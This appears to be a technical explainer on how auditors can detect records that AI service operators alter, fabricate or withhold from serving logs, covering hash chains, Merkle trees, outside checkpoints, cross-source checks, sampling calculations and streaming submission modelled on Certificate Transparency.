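# Detecting Altered or Withheld Records in the Logs AI Operators Give to Auditors

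## Operators, auditors and the logs that pass between them

An AI audit is a check by an outside party on what a company claims about its AI systems. Much of the evidence comes from logs, which are files that automatically record the requests a service received, when they arrived, which model answered, and how many words were in each request and response. The company that runs the service writes the logs, stores them and hands them over, so an auditor who relies on them needs a way to detect whether the company altered or withheld any records.

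The operator runs the service, writes its logs and submits them to the auditor. The auditor, which may be a private firm, a regulator or a team of inspectors under an international agreement, must judge whether the logs are true and complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of leading AI companies into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out deception on any point that matters only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible, so auditors still depend a good deal on material that the audited company supplies.

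### What a serving log holds

Investigators tend to come to a log with a narrow question. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank's risk team has to establish which version of the model was live in that channel at that hour, and with which prompt templates and settings. A serving log should answer the part about the version. It has one record per request, and a typical record might look like this:

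| Field | Example | Who else may know the value |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-7d21 | The customer, if the service returns it |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | The customer, roughly |
| Model version | model-b, build 14 | Nobody outside the operator with certainty |
| Tokens in and out | 812 and 1,450 | The customer, from the usage record |
| Hash of input, hash of output | 41c9…, e07b… | The customer, who can recompute both |

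Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and vendors bill by them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count tokens for every request, with separate figures for cached text and for the model's hidden reasoning. The vendor sends this usage record to the customer along with the answer, so the customer has a copy of some fields that is outside the operator's control.

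Vendors do not keep every log. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers customers an option with no retention. An auditor who arrives later will find gaps that have an innocent explanation. Operators may also protect privacy by logging a hash (a short fingerprint, explained below) instead of the text itself.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page) will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference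 database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 of the Act, in the Council of the EU's text, requires providers (roughly, the companies that put a system on the market) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 21 requires providers to give an authority access to the logs if it makes a reasoned request.

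None of these rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Before the amendment, all of the Act's rules were to apply by 2 August 2027.

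The amendment also keeps some systems outside the rules for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may limit the logging duties for AI inside regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

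Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires an operator to prevent itself from editing a log later, or to name a second record that an auditor could check the log against. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes a related complaint that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

### The compliant but untrusted operator

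The operator that matters most here is compliant but untrusted. It follows the audit procedure and delivers its files on time and in the agreed format, but it may alter or withhold records when doing so benefits it. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the audited party writes and may sign its own records, and it may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take. That last assumption simplifies the proofs but excludes fabricated records, which an untrusted operator might produce. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a more powerful adversary, the operator of a computing centre under inspection, who controls the workload, the number formats, and the machines' clocks and idle states. The inspector has one electricity meter that the operator cannot forge. Even in this model, the inspector assumes that the declared work ran, because a power meter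 cannot confirm it.

An honest operator with bad logging can leave the same traces as one that alters or withholds records. Machines crash halfway through writing a record, or log a repeated request twice. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, a storage migration destroys an hour of a server's log, including the only record that could have shown whether a person had approved a particular email. They would have the auditor return "undecidable" on that email and report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure. A missing record is therefore not enough to show intent. The pattern of missing records may help, since a crash tends to destroy everything logged in that hour, while a deliberate removal takes records that have something embarrassing in common.

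When an operator refuses an audit, the auditor knows what it did not get and needs legal force to obtain it. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office the power to impose periodic penalties on operators it supervises directly if they refuse an inspection or do not answer an information request. These penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover per day. The same article provides for fines on operators that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Those fines can reach the compliant but untrusted operator, but only after somebody notices that the information it supplied is deficient.

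The safeguards already in place against such an operator are easy to overrate. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use, fifteen of which have a commercial technical basis in production today. That readiness holds against a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

### Three kinds of false record, and a running example

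Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and submits one log file after midnight. The operator promised to withdraw an old model version, but that version still answered 1,000 of the day's requests, and the operator deletes those records before submitting the file. The auditor receives 999,000 records, all of them accurate. The missing records make up 0.1% of the total, or about one request every 86 seconds. The auditor cannot find the deleted records by reading the file, and an outside count of the day's traffic reveals the gap only if its error is less than 0.1%.

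This is an omission, a record left out. The operator could instead have kept all 1,000,000 records and changed the model version in 1,000 of them. That is a rewrite, and the daily total would still be right. Or it could have replaced the 1,000 with 1,000 records of requests that nobody sent, which are called fabrications. An operator can also use fabrications to explain away computing time spent on something undeclared.

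Zhao and colleagues borrow two long-standing terms from financial auditing, occurrence (did the recorded events happen?) and completeness (was every event recorded?). A fabrication fails on occurrence, and an omission fails on completeness. A rewrite in a sense fails on both, because a false record is present and the true one is absent. An auditor with a second record therefore has to check the log's entries against that record and that record's entries against the log.

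It also matters when the log becomes false. In the running example, the operator might delete the 1,000 records from storage at midnight, or it might run logging code that never writes them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with thieves who smuggle a model out of a data centre inside its ordinary responses, distinguishes the two cases. An attacker could log the answer the model would have given while sending something else over the network, so that the log is false from the start, or could tamper with a log that was correct when written. The paper proposes a cryptographic ledger of inference records, which protects records from tampering once they exist but doesn't prevent the operator from writing false ones.

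### The cryptographic building blocks

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. So an operator that hands over the hash of a record today cannot pass off a different record as the original next month. A hash used this way is a commitment, which binds the operator to the data without revealing it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a design for signed records of AI policy decisions, points out that a hash doesn't hide data with only a few possible values. If a field can hold only one of twenty model names, anyone can hash all twenty and see which one matches. The usual fix is to mix a secret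 random value into the data before hashing.

A hash chain puts records in order. The operator hashes each record together with the hash before it,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean "joined to". If somebody edits record 500, every hash from the 500th onwards changes. The weakness is that the operator holds the entire chain and can recompute it after the edit, and the new chain checks out as well as the old one did.

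A Merkle tree does a similar job with much shorter proofs. The operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For 1,000,000 records this takes 20 rounds of pairing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that a given record is in the tree, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash from each round, at most 20 hashes or 640 bytes, and the auditor recomputes the root. A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with additions only at the end. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses both proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends the same type of log for funding decisions, so that any later deletion or change will show.

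A digital signature is made with a private key that only the signer has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly these bytes. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, states, "A valid signature does not make a producer honest." An operator can sign a false record as easily as a true one. A trusted timestamp is an outside authority's signature over a hash of the data and the current time. It proves that the data existed by then, which rules out backdating.

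A checkpoint closes the gap in the hash chain. It is a commitment to the whole log so far, held by someone other than the operator, and can be as small as a Merkle root and a count of records. The outside holder is essential because an untrusted operator can replace the code, keys, logs and checking software on its own machines all together, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* explicitly offers no defence against an adversary who does that.

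Suppose the auditor in the running example takes a checkpoint at noon. If the operator removes a morning record at one o'clock, the log no longer matches the checkpoint, and the auditor can prove it. But if the operator removes the record at eleven, the checkpoint commits to the trimmed log and verification succeeds. The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is fixed outside the operator's control. With one file a day, it lasts up to 24 hours. Checkpoints protect the integrity of records after they are fixed, but they don't ensure that the log is complete.

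### Three ways to check

In a cross-source check, the auditor compares the operator's log with an independent record of the same events, one that the operator did not write and cannot change. This record can come from customers' usage records, a network gateway or a power meter. An event that appears in it but not in the log points to an omission.

With streaming submission, the operator sends records, or commitments to them, to the auditor continuously instead of in one later delivery. This shortens the exposure window, and an operator that wants to drop a record must decide before it knows what the auditor will ask about.

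Probe requests are requests the auditor sends while posing as an ordinary customer, so that it knows in advance what the log should contain. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing language model services, the auditor also poses as a normal user, but it reveals itself as soon as the answer arrives and demands a proof of the computation instead of waiting for a log.

These checks catch different things. Streaming would stop the midnight deletion but not the logging code that skips the old model's requests. A probe exposes that code only if the probe reaches the old model, and a comparison with customers' records works only for customers who kept them and are willing to share. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a network in which strangers' machines run AI models for one another, also uses different checks for different problems. Receipts (signed statements that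 each side keeps) show that both parties acknowledge a job, a public log shows whether the operator later hid or rewrote anything, and audits show whether the machine did the promised computation. The paper treats none of these as a substitute for another.

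## What can be proved about whether a log is complete

Signatures, hashes and checkpoints can establish a log's integrity but not its completeness. A record that the operator never wrote has no hash to check, so evidence of the omission has to come from outside the log. A short proof establishes this limit and indicates what kind of outside evidence an auditor needs.

### What a valid hash chain leaves open

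Each hash in a chain depends only on the records up to that point. If an operator deletes the last 50,000 records from a chain of 1,000,000, every link in the remaining 950,000 is therefore still valid. The same is true for any number of records deleted from the end, because every prefix of a valid chain is a valid chain. An auditor who has only the chain cannot tell a truncated log from one that was always shorter, as Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson note in *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a tool that screens genome-editing plans.

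Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. An intruder wants to delete the newest records because they lead up to the break-in. Ma and Tsudik found that a logging scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, which many later systems built on, does not detect truncation of records still stored on the logging machine unless the checking server knows the index of the latest record.

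An auditor can detect missing or altered records by using an outside checkpoint that includes the log's hash and a count of its entries. Suppose the auditor takes a checkpoint at 600,000 records. If the operator later delivers 550,000, the count shows that records are missing. If it delivers 600,000 with one of them changed, the hash no longer matches. But if the log grows to 1,000,000 records and the operator delivers only the first 700,000, both checks pass. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run in long loops, contains a proof that the guarantee does not cover entries added after the most recent checkpoint. Its design takes a checkpoint on every pass of the loop to keep the number of unprotected entries small. The proof assumes that the attacker lacks the secret key used for the hash chain. An untrusted operator usually holds its own keys, so only the outside checkpoint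 helps against it.

Numbering the records exposes gaps, such as a jump from record 999 to record 1,001, but the operator assigns the numbers and can number only the records it means to keep. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that the internet standards for signed system messages and for public Merkle-tree logs don't specify which events must produce a record. They only let a checker find messages lost in transit or confirm that a log has only grown. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, groups records into epochs and links each epoch to the one before. A missing epoch therefore breaks the chain, but an auditor with only the log cannot detect a missing action within an epoch.

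A log can earn a high grade for integrity without being complete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sorts logs into four levels, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. The running example's file of 999,000 records could reach the top level with the 1,000 deleted records still missing. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tamper-evident log for data workflows, explicitly assumes that the system that captures an event records it honestly. Even an honest system can lose information at that stage. *CATP* (2026), which issues signed receipts for the actions an agent was allowed to take, reports a test in which its software discarded a meaningful distinction in a command's arguments before hashing them, so no later verification could recover it.

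### Why an omission leaves no mark

Zhao and colleagues turn this blind spot into a proof. They begin with a claim that every action of some kind met a stated policy, and allow an auditor three verdicts on it:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records capture every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions complied.
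- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A sound rule may return "undecidable" as often as necessary.

The log cannot prove that the withdrawn model version in the running example answered no requests that day. In an honest case, the service handled 999,000 requests, all on the new version, and the operator logged them all. In a dishonest case, the service handled those same requests and 1,000 more on the old version, and the operator left the 1,000 out of the log. The operator submits the same file in both cases, so the hashes, the Merkle root and the signatures are identical. Any checkpoint is identical too, because the 1,000 records never entered the data that the checkpoint commits to.

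A rule that reads only this file must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the dishonest case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the honest one, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is the paper's first lemma, and the rest of the argument extends it.

Suppose the auditor also has some outside records, but a violation could always have taken place without changing any of them. Then any evidence that looks clean could be identical to what the auditor would hold if the operator had committed a violation and left it out of the log. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported". Adding signatures, chains or independently held checkpoints of the operator's own entries does not help, because the omitted action changes none of them. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash chain that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none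 of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

The proof covers only records that never reached a commitment. With one file a day, that includes everything the operator removes before midnight.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated record of a violation contradicts the claim, even if half of the other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires outside evidence that would have shown a violation wherever it occurred. An auditor with usage records from half of the customers might catch a dishonest operator but could not clear an honest one, because the other half's requests could include violations. An honest operator that did not arrange for a second record gets the same verdict, "undecidable", as one that is hiding violations.

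The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions and doesn't depend on any particular cryptography, so a better hash function or signature scheme won't avoid the result. But it gives only necessary conditions. A gateway that records all the traffic through it supports a claim only if no request can bypass the gateway, and the auditor has to establish that by inspecting the system.

### A worked case with emails

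In their teaching case, Zhao and colleagues imagine a firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. That statement is too vague to test, so the auditor rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a grant, a signed permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.

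Three systems keep records relevant to the claim. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any address. The auditor can't tell from this whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration doesn't record what anyone sent. The auditor then obtains the logs and looks up one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant for it, the server's log shows that a person approved that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway's log shows the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment hash, so this email complied. To confirm the claim, the auditor still has to match every other delivery in the same way.

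A second email, tx-23, went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but names no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the authorisation server's log contains no grant that covers it. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month, provided that no grant is missing from the server's log. The auditor must therefore know that the server's log, rather than the agent's, is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued the grant.

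The last case is a possible omission from the agent's log, which is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skipped its log, somebody may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the shared account. The server's log contains no grant for this email either, but P-7 applies only to emails that the agent sent, so the auditor can't decide whether the email complied until another record identifies the sender. The auditor could have settled this if the gateway had recorded which program submitted each email.

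The second record thus shows a discrepancy that no check of the signed log could have found, but not its cause. It counts as independent only because the case treats the agent and the team that runs it as the party under audit, while other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the server. An outside auditor who distrusts the whole firm would get all three logs from the operator, and so would need a record the firm doesn't control, such as the recipients' own mail records.

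### An accurate trace and an untrusted server

Computer scientists studied what an auditor could do with a good outside record well before AI services became a concern. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, consider a company that runs a web application, such as a wiki, on a cloud provider's machines and cannot see inside them. A collector accurately records every request and response, including any wrong responses. The server separately supplies reports about its own work, which the auditor does not trust. The auditor's machine, the verifier, must decide whether the responses are the ones the program should have produced. It is much weaker than the server, so it cannot simply rerun every request.

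The untrusted reports save the verifier work. The server uses them to group requests that took the same path through the program and to list every read and write of shared data. The verifier re-runs each group as a batch, performing identical steps only once. It works out the value of each read from the writes in the log rather than trusting the value the server claims to have read, because a server could invent a stored value and a response that agree with each other. It also checks those writes against its own re-run, and checks that the operations could have happened in an order consistent with the trace. It then compares every regenerated response with the one the collector captured. If the server left a request out of its reports, the verifier has no regenerated response to match the captured one, so it rejects.

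Tan and colleagues proved that this method accepts every honest run, and that a server can pass only by running the program or by doing something that looks the same from outside. Their working version for web applications gives slightly weaker guarantees, partly because the server has some freedom to choose values such as random numbers. In tests on three applications, the audit used between an eleventh and a fifth of the processor time needed to rerun everything, and it added less than 10% to the server's processing.

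The verifier depends on an accurate trace. It can tolerate any lie in the reports because it can check them against a true list of requests and responses. If the collector missed 1,000 requests, the verifier could not check what the server reported about them. For a period with no trace, Tan and colleagues' auditor has to trust the server's stored data. They also assume that the server cannot get its clients to send spurious requests, which would let it insert events into the history legitimately.

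When all the users are employees, their company can easily set up an accurate collector by recording the traffic at the edge of its own network. For a service open to the public, Tan and colleagues suggest trusting the cloud provider to collect the trace, or running the collector inside a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software it is running. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes a similar proposal for the gateway that an agent's actions pass through. The auditor would then rely on published code instead of the operator's word that every action went through the gateway, although a stolen hardware key could still defeat this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic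 for the auditor, who could later demand the data behind any hash.

An AI auditor usually couldn't copy the rest of the method, because re-running requests takes the program itself, and few operators will hand over their model. But the trace would be enough for the running example. It would contain 1,000,000 requests while the log contains 999,000, so the auditor could list the 1,000 that are missing.

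### PeerReview and signed acknowledgements

In an earlier system, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), machines that exchange messages keep evidence about each other instead of relying on a central collector. Every machine keeps a hash-chained log. The sender logs each message before sending it and attaches a signed hash of its log so far. The recipient also logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log. Each side then holds proof that the other recorded the exchange, and if either later removes the record, its log won't match the hash it signed.

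A machine might keep two logs and show a different one to each partner, so the machines forward the signed hashes they collect to designated witnesses, who check that all the hashes from one machine fit a single log. The witnesses also replay the log on a reference copy of the software to see whether the machine behaved as it should. PeerReview calls a machine "exposed" when somebody holds proof of its misbehaviour, and "suspected" when it fails to answer, which may only mean that the network is slow. A suspected machine can clear itself by replying.

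PeerReview detects a fault only if it affects a message that some honest machine sees, so two dishonest machines can conceal what passes between them. For an AI service, a customer with a signed acknowledgement of a request to the old model could prove that the operator deleted the record. If the request came from the operator's own staff, or from a customer willing to keep quiet, the auditor would get no such proof. *The Fault Detection Problem* proves more broadly that general detection in such systems is possible only for omission faults (roughly, failing to send a required message) and commission faults (roughly, sending a forbidden one).

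### The direction of sampling

Zhao and colleagues do not consider sampling, and under their rules an auditor who has checked 99% of the traffic still cannot call a claim supported. In practice, auditors check a sample and accept a small, stated risk of error. The sample gives evidence about omissions only if the auditor draws it from the right list.

Financial auditors looking for omitted items have long been required to sample from a source that includes them, because sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the others. To look for sales missing from a company's books, for example, an auditor starts from shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears as a sale. In the US, this rule is in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees company auditors.

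Sampling from the submitted log tests whether its records are true, and in the running example they all are. Comparing each sampled record with a good outside source can expose fabricated records, which are missing from that source, and rewritten ones, which disagree with it. To find omissions, the auditor has to draw requests from customers' usage records or a gateway's list and look for each one in the log.

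The auditor should draw the sample only after the operator has delivered the log or committed to it. An operator that knew which requests the auditor would look up could restore those records and leave out the rest.

### How many checks an auditor needs

Let $f$ be the fraction of events on the outside list that are missing from the log, and suppose the auditor draws $n$ events at random. One draw lands on an event that is in the log with probability $1-f$. All $n$ draws do so with probability $(1-f)^n$, in which case the auditor notices nothing. The chance of finding at least one omission is therefore

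$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

In the running example, $f$ is 0.001. With 3,000 checks, $(0.999)^{3000}$ is about 0.05, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of detecting the deletions. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their network taps and calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability. The formula assumes that the same event can be drawn twice, but with a list of a million events this hardly changes the result.

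The formula does not include the total volume of traffic, so an auditor needs the same 3,000 checks for a service with a billion requests a day if the operator hides the same fraction. A 95% chance of detection takes about $3/f$ checks, so halving the hidden fraction doubles the number of checks. If the operator deletes 100 records out of 1,000,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks. The auditor is very unlikely to find a single deleted record, because a 95% chance of finding it would require looking up 950,000 of the 1,000,000 requests.

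Accidental losses can cause false alarms. Suppose an honest operator's crashes destroy 100 records a day, spread across the traffic. An auditor who makes 3,000 checks will find at least one record missing on about 26% of days, and each of those days will produce a false alarm if the auditor treats any missing record as proof of concealment. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who finds a document missing asks whether the conclusion would change if the item were false, and what the reason for its absence implies about the integrity of management. For a log, this means investigating each missing record, and perhaps setting a threshold above the rate of loss that the auditor considers normal.

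### Why selective omission defeats a small random sample

An operator with something to hide has no reason to delete records at random. Suppose all 1,000 deletions fall within one class of 10,000 requests, such as those from a particular group of customers, so that one record in ten is missing from that class. If the auditor suspects the class and makes 30 checks inside it, the chance of finding at least one missing record is $1-(0.9)^{30}$, or about 96%. If the auditor spreads the 30 checks across all traffic, where one record in 1,000 is missing, the chance is only $1-(0.999)^{30}$, or about 3%.

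Three thousand random checks across all traffic have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 deletions, however concentrated they are. But each check may mean asking a customer for a record, and an auditor who can make only 30 needs to know where to look. The operator may also have very little to delete. If only 100 requests in the day were damaging, it can delete every record the auditor cared about, and 3,000 checks across all traffic would have about a 26% chance of detecting this, the same as for the honest operator with crashes.

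Financial auditors deal with this by dividing the items into similar groups and sampling within each, which the PCAOB standard recommends to reduce the number of checks. An AI auditor can do the same only if the outside list shows which group each request belongs to. An outsider can usually see the customer, time of day and size of a request, but can't see the model version, which the operator in the running example wants to conceal. The auditor therefore has to guess which visible groups the old model served, or send probe requests designed to reach it.

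The outside list may also leave out the requests whose records were deleted. Suppose half of the customers keep usage records and share them with the auditor. If the operator deletes records without regard to customer, about 0.1% of the events on the auditor's list will be missing from the log, and the formula still holds. But if the operator knows which customers keep records and deletes only requests from the others, $f$ is zero among the events the auditor can draw, and no number of checks will find an omission.

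## Submitting records as they are made: designs and tampering tests

An auditor who samples a log needs to know that the operator can no longer change it. With streaming submission, the operator submits each record soon after the event it describes, so the auditor can detect later edits and deletions. How well this works depends on how long the operator has to alter a record before submitting it (the exposure window) and what the operator knows during that time.

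### The exposure window in numbers

The service in the running example handles 1,000,000 requests a day (about 11.6 a second), and 1,000 of the daily requests go to the old model. If the operator commits to its records in batches, it can still change each record until that record's batch closes. The number of records it can change is highest just before the batch closes.

| Time between commitments | Records open just before the batch closes | Old-model records among them, on average |
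|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | about 41,700 | about 42 |
| 1 minute | about 690 | about 0.7 |
| 10 seconds | about 116 | about 0.1 |

The figures are based on even traffic, and a busy hour would leave more records open. The window is also a little longer because each commitment takes time to reach the auditor.

Hourly batches would defeat the midnight deletion, because by midnight the auditor would hold commitments to everything except the last hour's records. The operator could still remove the 42 or so old-model records from each batch before it closes. With ten-second batches, the operator would need software to do this, but the filter is easy to write because the operator knows which model answered each request as soon as it answers.

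A short window for submitting records protects best against tampering prompted by later events. Suppose a customer complains on Thursday about advice the service gave on Monday, and the operator wants Monday's log to show a different answer. On Monday, the operator could not have known which of that day's million records would matter, so a commitment made within an hour protects against this tampering nearly as well as one made within ten seconds.

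Submitting records as they are made constrains an operator much less if it knows from the start what it wants to hide. If its logging code skips the old model's requests or labels them with the new version's name, the auditor promptly receives a commitment to a false log.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Public logs of website certificates have worked this way for more than a decade. Browsers use a certificate to confirm a website's identity, so a certificate authority that issues one to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified logs that anyone can check for wrongly issued certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) later revised the design.

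When somebody submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp. This commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to a Merkle tree, computing the new root and signing it within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The signed root comes with a count of entries and a time, so anyone who keeps a copy has a checkpoint. Anyone with a signed timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is in the tree. If the operator can't provide it, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke the commitment.

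The exposure window can be twice the merge delay, because a log may take the full delay to add an entry and may also answer requests with a signed root as old as the delay. With a 24-hour delay, a bad certificate could be in use for 48 hours before anyone could find it in the log. An auditor who collects checkpoints from an AI operator could face the same doubling, so the auditor should measure the window from the event to the arrival of the commitment. The wording of the rule also matters, and *Maximum Merge Delay* (Joyce, 2018) points out that the 2013 specification's several statements about what must happen within the delay don't entirely agree.

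These logs' consistency proofs are small. Suppose an auditor holds the root $k$ of a log with four entries, and the log now has seven. The log supplies one more hash, $l$, which covers the three new entries. The auditor hashes $k$ and $l$ together and checks that the result equals the new root. Since the new root is computed from the same $k$, the first four entries must be the same as before. Most sizes need more hashes, but never more than $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ for a log of $n$ entries. For 1,000,000 records that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

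Whoever runs a log can get round this by showing different people different versions, each of which grows consistently, as a dishonest machine can in PeerReview. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to trust each log unless they can compare the signed roots they receive. Such comparison is called gossip, and the specification leaves open how to do it. An AI operator could show the auditor a log without the old model's requests, and show a second log to any customer who asks for proof that a request is recorded. The auditor would catch this by collecting signed roots from customers and comparing them with its own.

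Certificate logs also have a safeguard against omissions that AI logs lack. Browsers are supposed to reject certificates that come without signed timestamps from the logs, so an authority gains little by leaving a certificate out. An AI customer, however, gets a usable answer whether or not the operator logs it. Customers' software could reject answers without a signed receipt, but this would not cover requests from the operator's own staff.

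### Choices in designing a serving log

The operator can submit full records or only hashes. Full records let the auditor search the log at once, and the operator can't later claim to have lost them, but they may expose customers' text. With hashes, the records stay with the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses hashes, publishing a 32-byte root for each batch and encrypting the contents separately. The operator can release the key to a single event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read just those three. But if the operator loses the stored contents and nobody else has a copy, the root proves only that a log existed. An auditor should therefore treat a record as missing if the operator has submitted its hash but can't produce the record itself. Otherwise the operator could submit hashes of two versions of an awkward record and later reveal whichever one it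 prefers.

A batch can close after a set time or, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*, after a set number of records. At one event a second, a batch of 10 closes after ten seconds and a batch of 1,000 after about 17 minutes. The service in the running example would fill a batch of 1,000 in about 86 seconds, but would take longer at night, when traffic falls. Closing each batch at a set count or a set time, whichever comes first, keeps the window from growing when traffic is low. Smaller batches require more commitments. For 100,000 events, the operator would publish 100 roots with batches of 1,000 and 10,000 roots with batches of 10.

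Sequence numbers are more useful if each customer receives a signed receipt with the record's number along with the answer, because the log must later contain that record at that position. If an operator deleted a record and renumbered the rest, the later records would no longer match the numbers on customers' receipts. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* assigns the next number, writes the record, and then signs and returns such a receipt. If the write fails, the program stops instead of skipping the number, and on restart it rejects any log with a gap. An operator could still bypass the prototype by running the old model outside the numbered system, and only a customer who expected a receipt would notice.

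The auditor also needs to be able to tell an idle service from one that is withholding records. Under the Certificate Transparency rules, a log that accepts no submissions for a whole merge delay must sign the same root again with a fresh timestamp. These signatures serve as a heartbeat, so the auditor can tell from a missing one when the feed stopped. In the running example, a ten-second batch would almost never be empty, so a minute of silence would suggest a fault or withholding. Someone has to monitor the feed to notice such gaps, however. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists deliberate delay by the operator among its weaknesses, and its design lets work continue uncommitted while the publishing system is down.

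The next decision is who holds the checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes them on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers, so that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a keeper beforehand. According to the paper, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A regulator could also keep the checkpoints itself. A second copy elsewhere would protect the operator if an auditor lost or altered its own copy, and would make a split view harder to maintain.

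If the service answers the customer before it saves the record, a crash can erase the evidence of an answer that the customer already has. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* therefore marks each receipt to show whether the record had reached the disk. Waiting for the disk raised the median delay from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and it protects the record from a crash but not from the operator, who owns the disk. To ensure that the operator cannot erase the evidence of an answer already sent, the service would have to wait for the auditor to acknowledge each commitment before answering. Any outage at the auditor would then stop the service.

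A signed promise is a compromise between these options. The customer gets it immediately, and the operator has a fixed time to fulfill it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a network in which the gateway that assigns jobs signs such a promise before the work starts. The promise includes a hash of the model's weights, the settings and the price, and the customer keeps a copy. If the operator later changed the model version in its log, the log would contradict the customer's copy. The operator could still name one model in the promise and run another, and the paper leaves detecting this to audits of the computation.

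### Sealing records before the sample is known

Streaming also makes it easier to draw the audit sample at the right time, after the operator has sealed its records by committing to all of them. If the auditor chose the sample freely, the operator might suspect the auditor of bias, and outsiders might suspect the auditor of going easy on the operator. Choosing the sample with public randomness, a series of random values that an outside source publishes on a schedule, deals with both problems.

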